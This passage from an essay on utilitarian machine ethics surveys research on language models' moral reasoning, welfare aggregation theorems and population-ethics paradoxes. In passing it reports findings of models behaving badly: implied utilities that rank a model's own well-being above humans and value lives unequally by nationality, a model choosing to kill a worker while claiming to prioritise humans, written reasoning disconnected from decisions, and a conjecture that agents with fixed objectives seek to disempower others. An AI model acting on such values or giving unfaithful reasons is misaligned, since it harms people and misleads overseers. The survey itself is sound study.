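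That is a sensible safeguard, but it differs from adding up welfare. The raters who compare harmful replies are judging what would happen to other people, so the data contain only strangers' guesses about the victims' welfare. Jeremy's users had to guess in the same way when they typed in how much pleasure each action would bring to everyone else.

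## Language models that reason about welfare in words

A rater who considers how a fake review would hurt a restaurant's owner is reasoning about welfare in ordinary language. In 2006, no machine could do this. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not do so "for the foreseeable future". They gave the example of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which people would have to translate into logic before a robot could obey them.

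That premise was reasonable then but no longer holds. A user can now give a language model the utilitarian principle in one English sentence and describe a case in a few more. Without anyone writing a formula, the model will list the people affected, estimate what each would gain or lose, and recommend an action. This removes one of the original reasons for formalising ethics, but it doesn't answer the argument from trust, because a machine that can read an instruction may still fail to follow it.

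### What an English instruction can do

In their account of moral computation, Kanwal and colleagues treat adding up welfare as the simple part of utilitarian reasoning and expect most of the computation to go into representing everyone affected. In the logical systems, people did much of the representing by hand. A language model can often do it unprompted because it has learned from a vast amount of text what tends to happen to whom.

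When a model does leave someone's welfare out, a one-sentence instruction may be enough to correct it. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) scored ten models on whether they considered animals during tasks that didn't ask them to. Adding an ethical instruction in plain English raised every model's score by 17 to 77 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was among the models that gained most, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. This required no formal definition of activities such as bullfighting. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but made little use of it by default, so a designer who wants them to consider animals still has to tell them to.

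Models' estimates of harm also partly match people's. For *UtilityBench* (2026), 25 people and a set of language models each ranked 1,500 cases by how bad the consequences were. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. A ranking is useful for deciding which of two harms is worse, but it doesn't show how much worse, which a utilitarian needs to know to add harms together.

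Early tests such as the ETHICS dataset of 2020 compared models' moral answers with fixed labels. *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning instead. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a language model checks which of these criteria another model's written reasoning meets. On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told models which moral theory to follow. Their average score was 64.8% for Bentham's act utilitarianism, about the same as for Kant's ethics and better than for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. On the main set, the models met about four in five of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against each other, which is most of what a utilitarian does.

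### Training a model to be utilitarian

A model's response to an instruction also depends on everything else it has learned, so designers might prefer to train the model to follow the principle. Tennant's team did this with payoffs in games, and *MoralReason* did it with written dilemmas. *MoralReason* used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and the researchers recorded which action it chose each time. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 of the dilemmas where the three theories disagreed.

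The model earned 3 points for choosing the action labelled utilitarian, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list of utilitarian vocabulary, up to 2 points.

The training carried over to cases the model hadn't seen. When the researchers tested it on 50 new dilemmas, with nothing in the prompt about utilitarianism, its utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The same method raised a deontological model's score from 0.207 to 0.657, but didn't make a model any more of a virtue ethicist. These scores measure how well a model's choices fit one theory compared with the other two, so 0.964 doesn't mean the utilitarian model chose the utilitarian action 96% of the time.

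It is less clear what the model learned. A response earns the full vocabulary bonus for using seven words from the list, whether or not they affected the choice. The labels also come from one language model's judgments about what a utilitarian would do. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the choice labeled utilitarian is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, since an army that kills the wounded gives its enemies a reason never to surrender. And because the labels come with no welfare figures, training never required the model to add up welfare correctly. It might have done well just by learning to pick the more drastic option.

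### Adding welfare or sounding utilitarian

A better way to test whether a model adds up welfare is to change the numbers and see whether its choice changes. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. They varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1 and kept everything else about the people the same.

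A machine that simply counted lives would always act when acting saved more lives than it lost, and never when it lost more. The models' choices changed much more gradually with the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, so they weren't just comparing totals. Llama 3.2 90B acted in about 10% of cases at the worst ratio and 60% at the best, where acting would have saved ten lives for each one lost. When the researchers presented the same dilemmas as pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio, even though all the models could read the text in the pictures almost perfectly.

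*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes a model's answer about whether a library service should fund its busiest branches or spread the money evenly. The model wrote that, from a utilitarian perspective, funding the busy branches may maximise library use and benefit more users. This answer replaces welfare with library use and then with the number of people who benefit, which is easy to miss because it sounds utilitarian. It leaves out the possibility that a small branch matters far more to each of its users.

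Researchers sometimes make a similar substitution. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had language models share out resources over many rounds and found that most had "a strong utilitarian preference", because they favoured efficiency even when it led to severe inequality. It measured efficiency as return on investment. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, so a high return means that resources went to those that used them most productively. A utilitarian would want to know whether the recipients were better off.

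On questionnaires, models tend to accept only half of utilitarianism. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a scale that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes in people. Some statements are about helping everyone impartially, even at a personal sacrifice, and others are about harming some people for the greater good. A utilitarian should agree with both kinds. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

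| | Impartial help | Harm for the greater good |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |

Most of the models endorsed impartial help more strongly than the public did and were also more opposed to causing harm, a combination that matches no established moral theory. Marraffini and colleagues got similar results with 90 new statements. These models are now old, but newer ones show the same reluctance to cause harm.

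### What models' choices imply about the value of lives

Researchers can also infer what a model values from many of its choices, rather than from its explanations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome, much as preference learning fits a reward to people's choices. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities explained its choices. The largest models preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X less than 1% of the time.

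Hibbard's argument implies, though, that a consistent ranking needn't be utilitarian. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly. Weights like these would reverse many verdicts. Halving the weight of Ana's welfare was enough to make B the better action, and the trade between American and Japanese lives implies a factor of ten.

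The models also failed to add. To compare different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted this curve, which often matched the choices very well:

**U(N) = a ln(N) + b**

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants for each country. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. If U were a simple sum of lives, 100 lives would be worth ten times as much as 10. An agent that maximised the expected value of this curve would rather save 32 people for certain than take a 50–50 gamble between saving 1 and saving 1,000, although the gamble saves about 500 on average.

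Models' ratings of feelings flatten out even more. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine chat models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12. On the curve fitted to GPT-4o-mini's ratings, winning £12 feels at most about 13% better than winning 20p. The models saw one outcome at a time, and comparing outcomes side by side might help. But a program like Jeremy would go badly wrong if it took its estimates of pleasure from ratings like these.

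It is also doubtful that a model has one fixed set of weights. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility experiment on five models with 50 outcomes, asking each question both on its own and within a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates of exchange changed a lot. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model never ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death when asked the question on its own, but when writing a school essay it did so for deaths in six of seven world regions.

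*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models set different compensation for an hour's delay in different countries. A utilitarian who cared equally about everyone might do the same, because a given sum of money usually does more good where people are poorer. This reason doesn't apply to choices between one life and another.

### The same sum in different words

A utilitarian verdict shouldn't change if someone rewords the question without changing anyone's welfare. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested whether language models meet this standard on the runaway trolley and on the footbridge case, where the only way to save five people is to push someone in front of the trolley. One prompt referred to each dilemma by name and asked "Should I?", and another described the situation in full. The table shows how often each model chose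 to sacrifice one person to save five.

| Model | Trolley, by name | Trolley, described | Footbridge, by name | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's 14% mostly reflects refusals and evasive answers, not moral objections to pulling the lever. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was morally permissible, instead of asking "Should I?", GPT-4o-mini's approval of pushing in the footbridge case rose from 7% to 92%. On the trolley case, it also answered "Yes" when he swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its perfect score there is weak evidence that it favours pulling the lever. Results also varied by day, even with an identical prompt and the same model version. GPT-4o chose to pull the lever 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on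 14 March. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed something else in its system, such as a safety filter.

These prompts left the models free to follow any moral theory, but *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) told ten small and medium-sized models which priorities to follow in 90 dilemmas. Its "utility" instruction was to harm as few humans as possible, then as few animals, then as few robots, the same ranking that *MoralityGym* used. All ten models pulled the lever in the trolley problem in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone, nine of the ten refused more than half the time, even though the instruction required it. They complied even less often when the instruction required throwing someone off a lifeboat or killing a patient for organs.

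The dilemmas stated the consequences and the instruction said what to minimise, so when the models refused, they weren't following the principle they had been given. In real life, a utilitarian might also refuse, because of the wider effects of such killings. Singh and colleagues think safety training taught the models to avoid anything that resembles direct harm. Most people would be glad of that in a chatbot, but it means the models' restraint doesn't come from weighing consequences. In 14% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, the answer was wrong both with and without the instruction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do better.

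A model's verdicts also depend on the language it reads and reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave nine models stories in English or Chinese and separately varied which of the two languages they reasoned in. Changing only the input language or only the reasoning language reversed 8% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the model and the set of stories.

### Whether the reasons produce the choice

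A model's written reasons are useful evidence only if they are connected to its decision. In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, the reasons contradicted the decision. The model, Command-R 7B, had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a burning high-rise, with instructions to put humans first. It chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots. It explained that the robots could help to rescue people in future and that its action "prioritises human life over robot destruction".

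Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this kind of mismatch in 13 models. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers belonged to the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. They call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development behind it. In most models the reasons and choices broadly matched, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave principled reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This evidence is fairly weak, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than actions, and the same action, such as returning a lost wallet, can come from principle or from fear of being caught.

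*MoReBench* reports that models whose private thinking scored well tended to give better final answers, but the correlation was only 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither result was statistically significant. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. If a researcher changes Ana's 9 to a 7 partway through a model's reasoning and the model still recommends A, the reasoning did not produce the answer.

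Sometimes a model may have no written reasoning to edit. *MoReBench* found that in five model families, the largest model's written reasoning didn't score highest, and suggests that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A model that did this could weigh everyone's welfare correctly and leave no record of it, or decide some other way and then write out a careful welfare calculation.

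Even when a model writes out its moral reasoning, readers can miss errors in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers noticed missing steps less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and that their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. This is a problem for utilitarian reasoning, because a model that leaves someone's welfare out of the sum has skipped a step.

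### From judging to acting

A model that reaches the right verdict may not act on it. In 2025, researchers had frontier models play prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which doing the right thing meant giving up some of their own payoff. The models differed widely, and none behaved morally throughout.

When a language model fails to maximise the group's total payoff, misunderstanding the payoffs probably isn't the main reason. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could either use a local option or make a query that cost them something but benefited the group. Five current models, including Claude Fable and Claude Opus, almost always identified which option had the higher payoff for themselves, but they made different choices. Fable and a model called Muse chose the query more than half the time at every payoff tested, while others switched to the local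 option when their own share of the benefit became small enough.

The utilities that researchers infer from forced choices may also have little effect on other behaviour. *Utility Engineering* found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in just over 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used 8,400 blind comparisons to test whether models produce better work when that work serves an outcome they rank highly, and found no overall effect. These results make GPT-4o's apparent bias against Americans less worrying, but they also suggest that even a model with perfectly utilitarian preferences might not act on them.

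### Letting a program do the sum

A logicist can fairly reply that none of this guarantees a model will always follow the principle. A model that follows it in a thousand tests may stop following it when someone rewords the question, and nobody can list every wording in advance. A theorem prover derives the same conclusions from the same formulas every time.

Defenders of language models can answer that a prover cannot reason about a situation nobody has formalised. To assess a travel booking that includes a bullfight, it would need formulas for bulls, suffering and tickets. The robot in Bringsjord and colleagues' plan would stop and call for help, which is sensible in a hospital with staff on duty but useless for the millions of unforeseen questions people ask chatbots every day. When the stakes are low, an unreliable answer can be better than none.

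The evidence suggests dividing the work, because models are better at recognising who is affected than at weighing the results consistently. A model could read the description of a case and write down a number for each person under each action. It could then write a short program to find the best action, for example this line of Python:

`max(welfare, key=lambda a: sum(welfare[a].values()))`

For Ana, Ben and Cai, an ordinary computer running this line would return A, because 11 is more than 10. The line contains no weights, so everyone counts equally, and a thousand lives count a thousand times as much as one. It also contains no penalty for pushing people. As long as the machine acts on the result, the stated sum produces the choice, and anyone can check this by changing a number and running the program again. Bringsjord and colleagues placed their work in the spirit of the philosopher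 Leibniz, who hoped that people in a dispute would one day sit down at their abacuses and say "Let us calculate". A language model with a calculator fits that picture at least as well as a theorem prover does.

The numbers still come from the model, though, and a different wording might lead it to give Ana 7 instead of 9, which would make B the winner. The model could also produce figures that fit a decision it had already made. Command-R, for example, could have justified pushing the worker by entering a large enough benefit from future rescues. Designers can make it harder to fit the figures to a decision by having separate copies of the model estimate each person's welfare without seeing the other estimates. They can also average the results of many attempts, since *UtilityBench* found that the models' ranking of harms came closer to people's as the researchers combined more judgements.

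A model could instead write formulas for a logical system, such as causal equations for HERA, which would work out the consequences as well as the total. But translating an answer into logic doesn't add information that the answer left out. *Incoherent by Design?* turns models' answers into formulas to check whether they are consistent. Its formulas for the library case state that funding the busy branches maximises use and benefits the greater number. A prover could check these formulas for contradictions with the model's other answers, but it couldn't add up welfare, because the answer didn't specify how much anyone would gain.

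## What every method needs before it can add welfare

If the model's answer about the library had included how much each reader would gain, a theorem prover or a line of Python could have found the larger total. Logicists and their critics argue mostly about that last step. But a utilitarian machine can go wrong before it adds anything, because someone must first put different people's welfare on one scale and decide how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. Economists and philosophers have long worked on these problems, and some have proved that no solution will satisfy everybody.

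### How much one of Ana's points is worth

Action A gives Ana, Ben and Cai a total of 11 points, and action B gives them 10. Ana gets 9 points from A and 3 from B. Halving her numbers makes B win, and A wins only if a point for Ana is worth more than five sixths of a point for the others. The designers therefore need to know the size of Ana's unit quite precisely, and they can't learn it from her choices.

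Ana's choices between gambles reveal more about her utilities than her choices between certain outcomes, which reveal only the order of her preferences. Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of an outcome worth 0. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, B must then be worth a third as much to her as A. Utilities of 9 for A and 3 for B fit this, but so do 4.5 and 1.5, or 900 and 300, because Ana would accept the same gambles on all three scales.

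The economist John Harsanyi (2008) pointed out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utilitarians need to measure everyone's utility in the same units, but not from the same zero point. If we add 5 to both of Ana's scores, the totals become 16 and 15, and A still wins by one. A rule that protects the worst-off instead requires knowing who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

Many economists have thought comparisons of different people's welfare meaningless, since nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replied that people make them all the time, for instance when they ask which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He supposed that the same psychological laws determine how everyone's utility depends on their circumstances and personal traits. We know little about these laws, so we often make mistakes, especially about people from very different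 backgrounds, but this doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. Harsanyi admitted that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as how much the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it.

One shortcut is to give everyone's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. With two options and no ties, this is the same as a majority vote. Ana gets 1 from A and 0 from B, and Ben and Cai get the reverse, so B wins by 2 to 1.

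Learning utilities from choices also requires an assumption about how to compare people. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap in utility, so someone with a gap of 0.8 and a β of 5 chooses exactly like someone with a gap of 0.4 and a β of 10. Developers who give everyone the same β are assuming a comparison between people that can't be learned from the data. Jeremy's designers made a similar assumption when they gave every user the same menu of pleasures.

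### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The classical utilitarians never gave much of an argument for adding welfare, as opposed to combining it in some other way. Harsanyi supplied one in 1955 with his aggregation theorem, which has three assumptions:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The theory requires that any two prospects are comparable, that the ranking is transitive, that mixing the same third prospect into both doesn't change which is better, and that no prospect is infinitely better or worse than another.
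2. The moral ranking of prospects obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities, where every weight is positive:

**V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ**

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit, which can be simplified further. Ben would like an apple and Cai would like a strawberry. In one gamble, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives them nothing. In another, heads gives only Ben his fruit and tails gives only Cai the strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and, by the third assumption, equally good overall.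 The second assumption then requires the two expected values to be equal:

**½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ben only) + ½V(Cai only)**

If we set V(neither) to 0, we get V(both) = V(Ben only) + V(Cai only), which is addition.

Someone who cares about equality for its own sake will object that the second gamble is worse, because it always leaves one person with fruit and the other without. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists this objection among the reasons people have given for rejecting the third assumption.

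The theorem helps logicists in one respect, because a prover could derive the principle of adding from Harsanyi's assumptions instead of taking it as an axiom. It couldn't derive the weights, though. Giving everyone a weight of 1 selects A, giving Ana a weight of ½ selects B, and both weightings satisfy all three assumptions. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes weighted utilitarianism at most. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk settle the weights with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply that principle, someone must already be able to tell when Ana and Ben are equally well off.

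### Whether the theorem's numbers measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities, which come from how good various gambles are for a person, might not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered even the more informative of Harsanyi's theorems "primarily a representation theorem". John Weymark later stated the objection formally, and in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he examined several attempts to answer it.

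Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Then a guaranteed welfare of 4 is exactly as good for someone as a 50–50 gamble between 9 and 1, even though the gamble's average welfare is 5.

| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Welfare under B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Utility under A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Utility under B | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2 | 5.46 |

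Adding utilities favours B, while adding welfare favours A. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, which in this case is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A machine that inferred people's utilities from the risks they take could therefore add them correctly without being utilitarian.

Harsanyi's conclusion would be fully utilitarian if a gamble were always exactly as good for someone as its average welfare. That is hard to believe, because it implies that a fair double-or-quits bet on all of one's welfare is as good as declining it. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that "twice as much well-being" probably had no exact meaning before decision theory, just as "a box twice as big" could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. If so, Harsanyi's utilities are a legitimate way to make the idea precise, and his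 dispute with Sen is largely about words.

She may well be right, but a designer still has to pick a measure, and the choice can decide between A and B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several alternatives. One counts the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can notice, so a more sensitive person gains more from the same pay rise. Another is based on how many years in one state would be as good as a single year in a better one, which assumes that welfare adds up over time.

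### When the number of people changes

For a fixed group of people, maximising total welfare also maximises average welfare. The two goals can conflict when an action affects who is born or who survives. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) gives an example that starts with one very happy person. Negative numbers stand for lives that are bad for the people who live them.

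| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same person and two people at 1 | 102 | 34 |
| The same person and one person at −1 | 99 | 49.5 |

Someone who maximises total welfare would rather add the two people whose lives are just worth living, while someone who maximises the average would rather add the one whose life is bad. Arrhenius calls the second result the Sadistic Conclusion. He used the example against a compromise between the two views, which gives each additional person less weight. With one choice of weights, adding the two people scores about 92 and adding the one scores about 94, so the bad life ranks higher under the compromise too.

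The zero point matters here, although it didn't for Ana, Ben and Cai. If a neutral life is at 2 on this scale, the two people at 1 have bad lives, and adding them lowers the total.

Total welfare has a well-known problem of its own, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1,000 billion, so 1,001 billion people at 1 would be a better population, even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit also showed how hard this is to avoid. Consider three populations:

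| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 10 and 10 at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| Even | 20 people at 8 | 160 | 8 |

Mixed seems at least as good as Small, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. Even seems better than Mixed, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. Yet many people think Small is better than Even, since otherwise we could repeat these steps until everyone's life was barely worth living. These three judgements are inconsistent, because the first two together imply that Even is better than Small.

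Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded this paradox in a deontic logic, and a theorem prover confirmed the contradiction. A second program found that the three judgements become consistent if transitivity is weakened, for example by ruling out only cycles in which each option is strictly better than the next. Logic is useful here because it shows exactly which assumption someone could relax. But a utilitarian cannot relax this one, because totals are always transitive, so if 160 is more than 140 and 140 is more than 100, then 160 is more than 100.

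Arrhenius proved something more general. No complete ranking of populations that depends only on welfare can satisfy all six of these conditions:

| Condition | Met by total welfare? | Met by average welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Of two populations of the same size, one is better if all its members are better off than anyone in the other | Yes | Yes |
| If adding some people who are worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad | Yes | Yes |
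| Adding enough very happy people and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of people with barely good lives | Yes | Yes |
| An equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives | Yes | No |
| Some very happy population is at least as good as any population of barely good lives | No | Yes |

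### Eckersley's case against objective functions

Because of such theorems, Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. An objective function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if it ranks populations it must violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley thinks this already matters for systems that help allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, because they trade off patients' lifespans, quality of life and fertility. Learning the objective from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

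He offers two alternatives. The first is a partial order, which can rank one outcome above another, rank them as equal, or leave the two unranked. He proves that it must leave open at least two of the comparisons in the circle. For example, if a machine left open only whether Small is better than Even, it would still rank Even above Mixed and Mixed at least as high as Small. Those rankings imply that Even is better than Small, so the machine also has to leave open how Small compares with Mixed.

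The second alternative gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that Small is better than Even. Any ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a one-in-three or greater chance of being wrong. For a circle of *k* judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/*k* or more.

A machine that can't rank its options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range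 of objectives.

A utilitarian can reply that adding up welfare involves no contradiction. It violates only one of Arrhenius's six conditions, and anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, as some philosophers do, can reject that condition. Spears and Budolfson support this reply in *Repugnant conclusions* by arguing that, on a broad enough definition, every candidate ranking in population economics has some repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, answers the utilitarian with a theorem that replaces the disputed condition with a weaker one, which he expects more people to find convincing.

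Eckersley anticipates the reply and answers that building any of these unwelcome implications into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about them. That is a strong argument against using a total utilitarian machine in a public hospital, whose patients never agreed to the theory, but it doesn't show that a machine can't follow it. Arrhenius's theorem also applies to any complete ranking by welfare, whether a machine derives the ranking from axioms, calculates it or learns it.

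### Values without a common measure

All of this assumes that each person's welfare in an outcome is a single number. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges that kind of assumption with an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for these values, and no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

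Utilitarians can resist part of this argument. They care about liberty only because it makes people's lives go better, so they never have to weigh liberty against welfare. Arrhenius similarly argues that people who value only welfare need a reason based on welfare to call two populations incomparable. But the same difficulty can still arise within a single life. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A utilitarian who counts both achievement and close relationships as parts of welfare needs to know how much of one makes up for losing the other.

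Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a simpler case from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Adding cream improves the pie, yet she may still find neither the improved pie nor the sorbet tastier. No set of numbers fits these judgements, because if neither dessert is tastier at first, both must have the same score, say 7, and the improved pie must then score higher than the sorbet. Goodman concludes that an objective function can't always represent human choices.

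This example is awkward even for a hedonist, since it involves only one kind of pleasure. The hedonist's best reply is that one dessert does taste slightly better and the diner can't tell which. Goodman, following Chang, answers that a person is the authority on how things taste to her. But people can easily be unsure which of two very different pleasures is greater, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

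*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people who rate language models' answers usually have to pick one, which hides cases where they can't compare the two. They may then pick differently on different days and so look irrational. Suppose the diner splits her choices evenly between pie and sorbet, and also between pie with cream and sorbet, but nearly always prefers pie with cream to plain pie. To fit the even splits, a Bradley-Terry model would have to treat all three desserts as equal, which contradicts her preference for cream, so its fitted scores would be a compromise that misdescribes her preferences.

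Using more than one objective solves this. A machine with two utility functions, for example, could prefer one dessert to another only if both functions assign it a higher value.

| | Pie | Pie with cream | Sorbet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Second function | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Both functions rank pie with cream above plain pie, but they disagree about how either compares with sorbet. The machine can therefore represent the diner's judgements with ordinary numbers. Benavoli and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption that people can compare every pair of options, and Wang explores an ensemble as a possible remedy. Wang warns that it isn't enough to list the options that no other option beats on every objective. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on such a list, even though the choice between them is easy.

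*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises a different objection to single objectives, that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two options scores at least 5 and the third scores 4. Never selecting the third option is a serious defect if the objectives are safety and privacy, but if they are the welfare of two people, a utilitarian wants the machine to reject it, because its total is 8 and the others each total 10.

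### What helps someone who needs the sum

Logic has an advantage over a standard objective function because it can leave two options unranked. In Parent and Benzmüller's logic, an option can count as best if nothing is strictly better, so two incomparable options can both be permissible. But partial orders and sets of utility functions can do the same without a deontic logic, so this is a reason to avoid a single objective, but it doesn't make logic necessary.

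Leaving comparisons open is also of limited use to a utilitarian, who still needs to know which total is larger. Suppose Ana's welfare under A is known only to be between 7 and 9, and all the other numbers are certain. The total for A is then between 9 and 11, so it could be higher or lower than B's total of 10. If better evidence narrows Ana's range to between 8.5 and 9, A's total is at least 10.5, which is larger than B's. The machine can calculate these ranges by adding the lowest numbers and then the highest, but it lacks the evidence about Ana needed to narrow them.

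Learning can help supply that evidence. Nobody can write down the psychological laws that Harsanyi had in mind, but a system that has learned from many people's lives might estimate how a person like Ana would respond to A. This is more useful to a utilitarian than the ability to represent a gap, because it can bring the machine closer to the right total. The system still can't discover the common scale on its own, so someone has to decide what would count as equal welfare for Ana and Ben. The system can then extend that standard to people and situations its designers never considered.

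A utilitarian machine's estimates should come with a range. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where a robot assists a person who sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A utilitarian machine can also use the range to work out whether learning more about Ana is worth the delay.

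## Proof, testing, and logic used to check learned systems

Even if engineers have good estimates of everyone's welfare and have trained a machine to act on them, people still need a reason to believe that it will. In their argument from trust, logicists claim that only proof can provide that reason. If they are right, the machine itself still may not need to produce the proof.

The designers of a drone that delivers medical supplies could have it derive every move from axioms and refuse to fly without a proof. They could instead train it by trial and error, then use a model of the city to prove that the finished policy avoids a playground on at least 75% of flights. Or they could fly the trained drone many times and count how often it avoids the playground. Only the drone that works from axioms reasons in logic. When engineers prove something about a trained policy, they do the logical reasoning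 themselves, and they can finish it before anyone switches the drone on.

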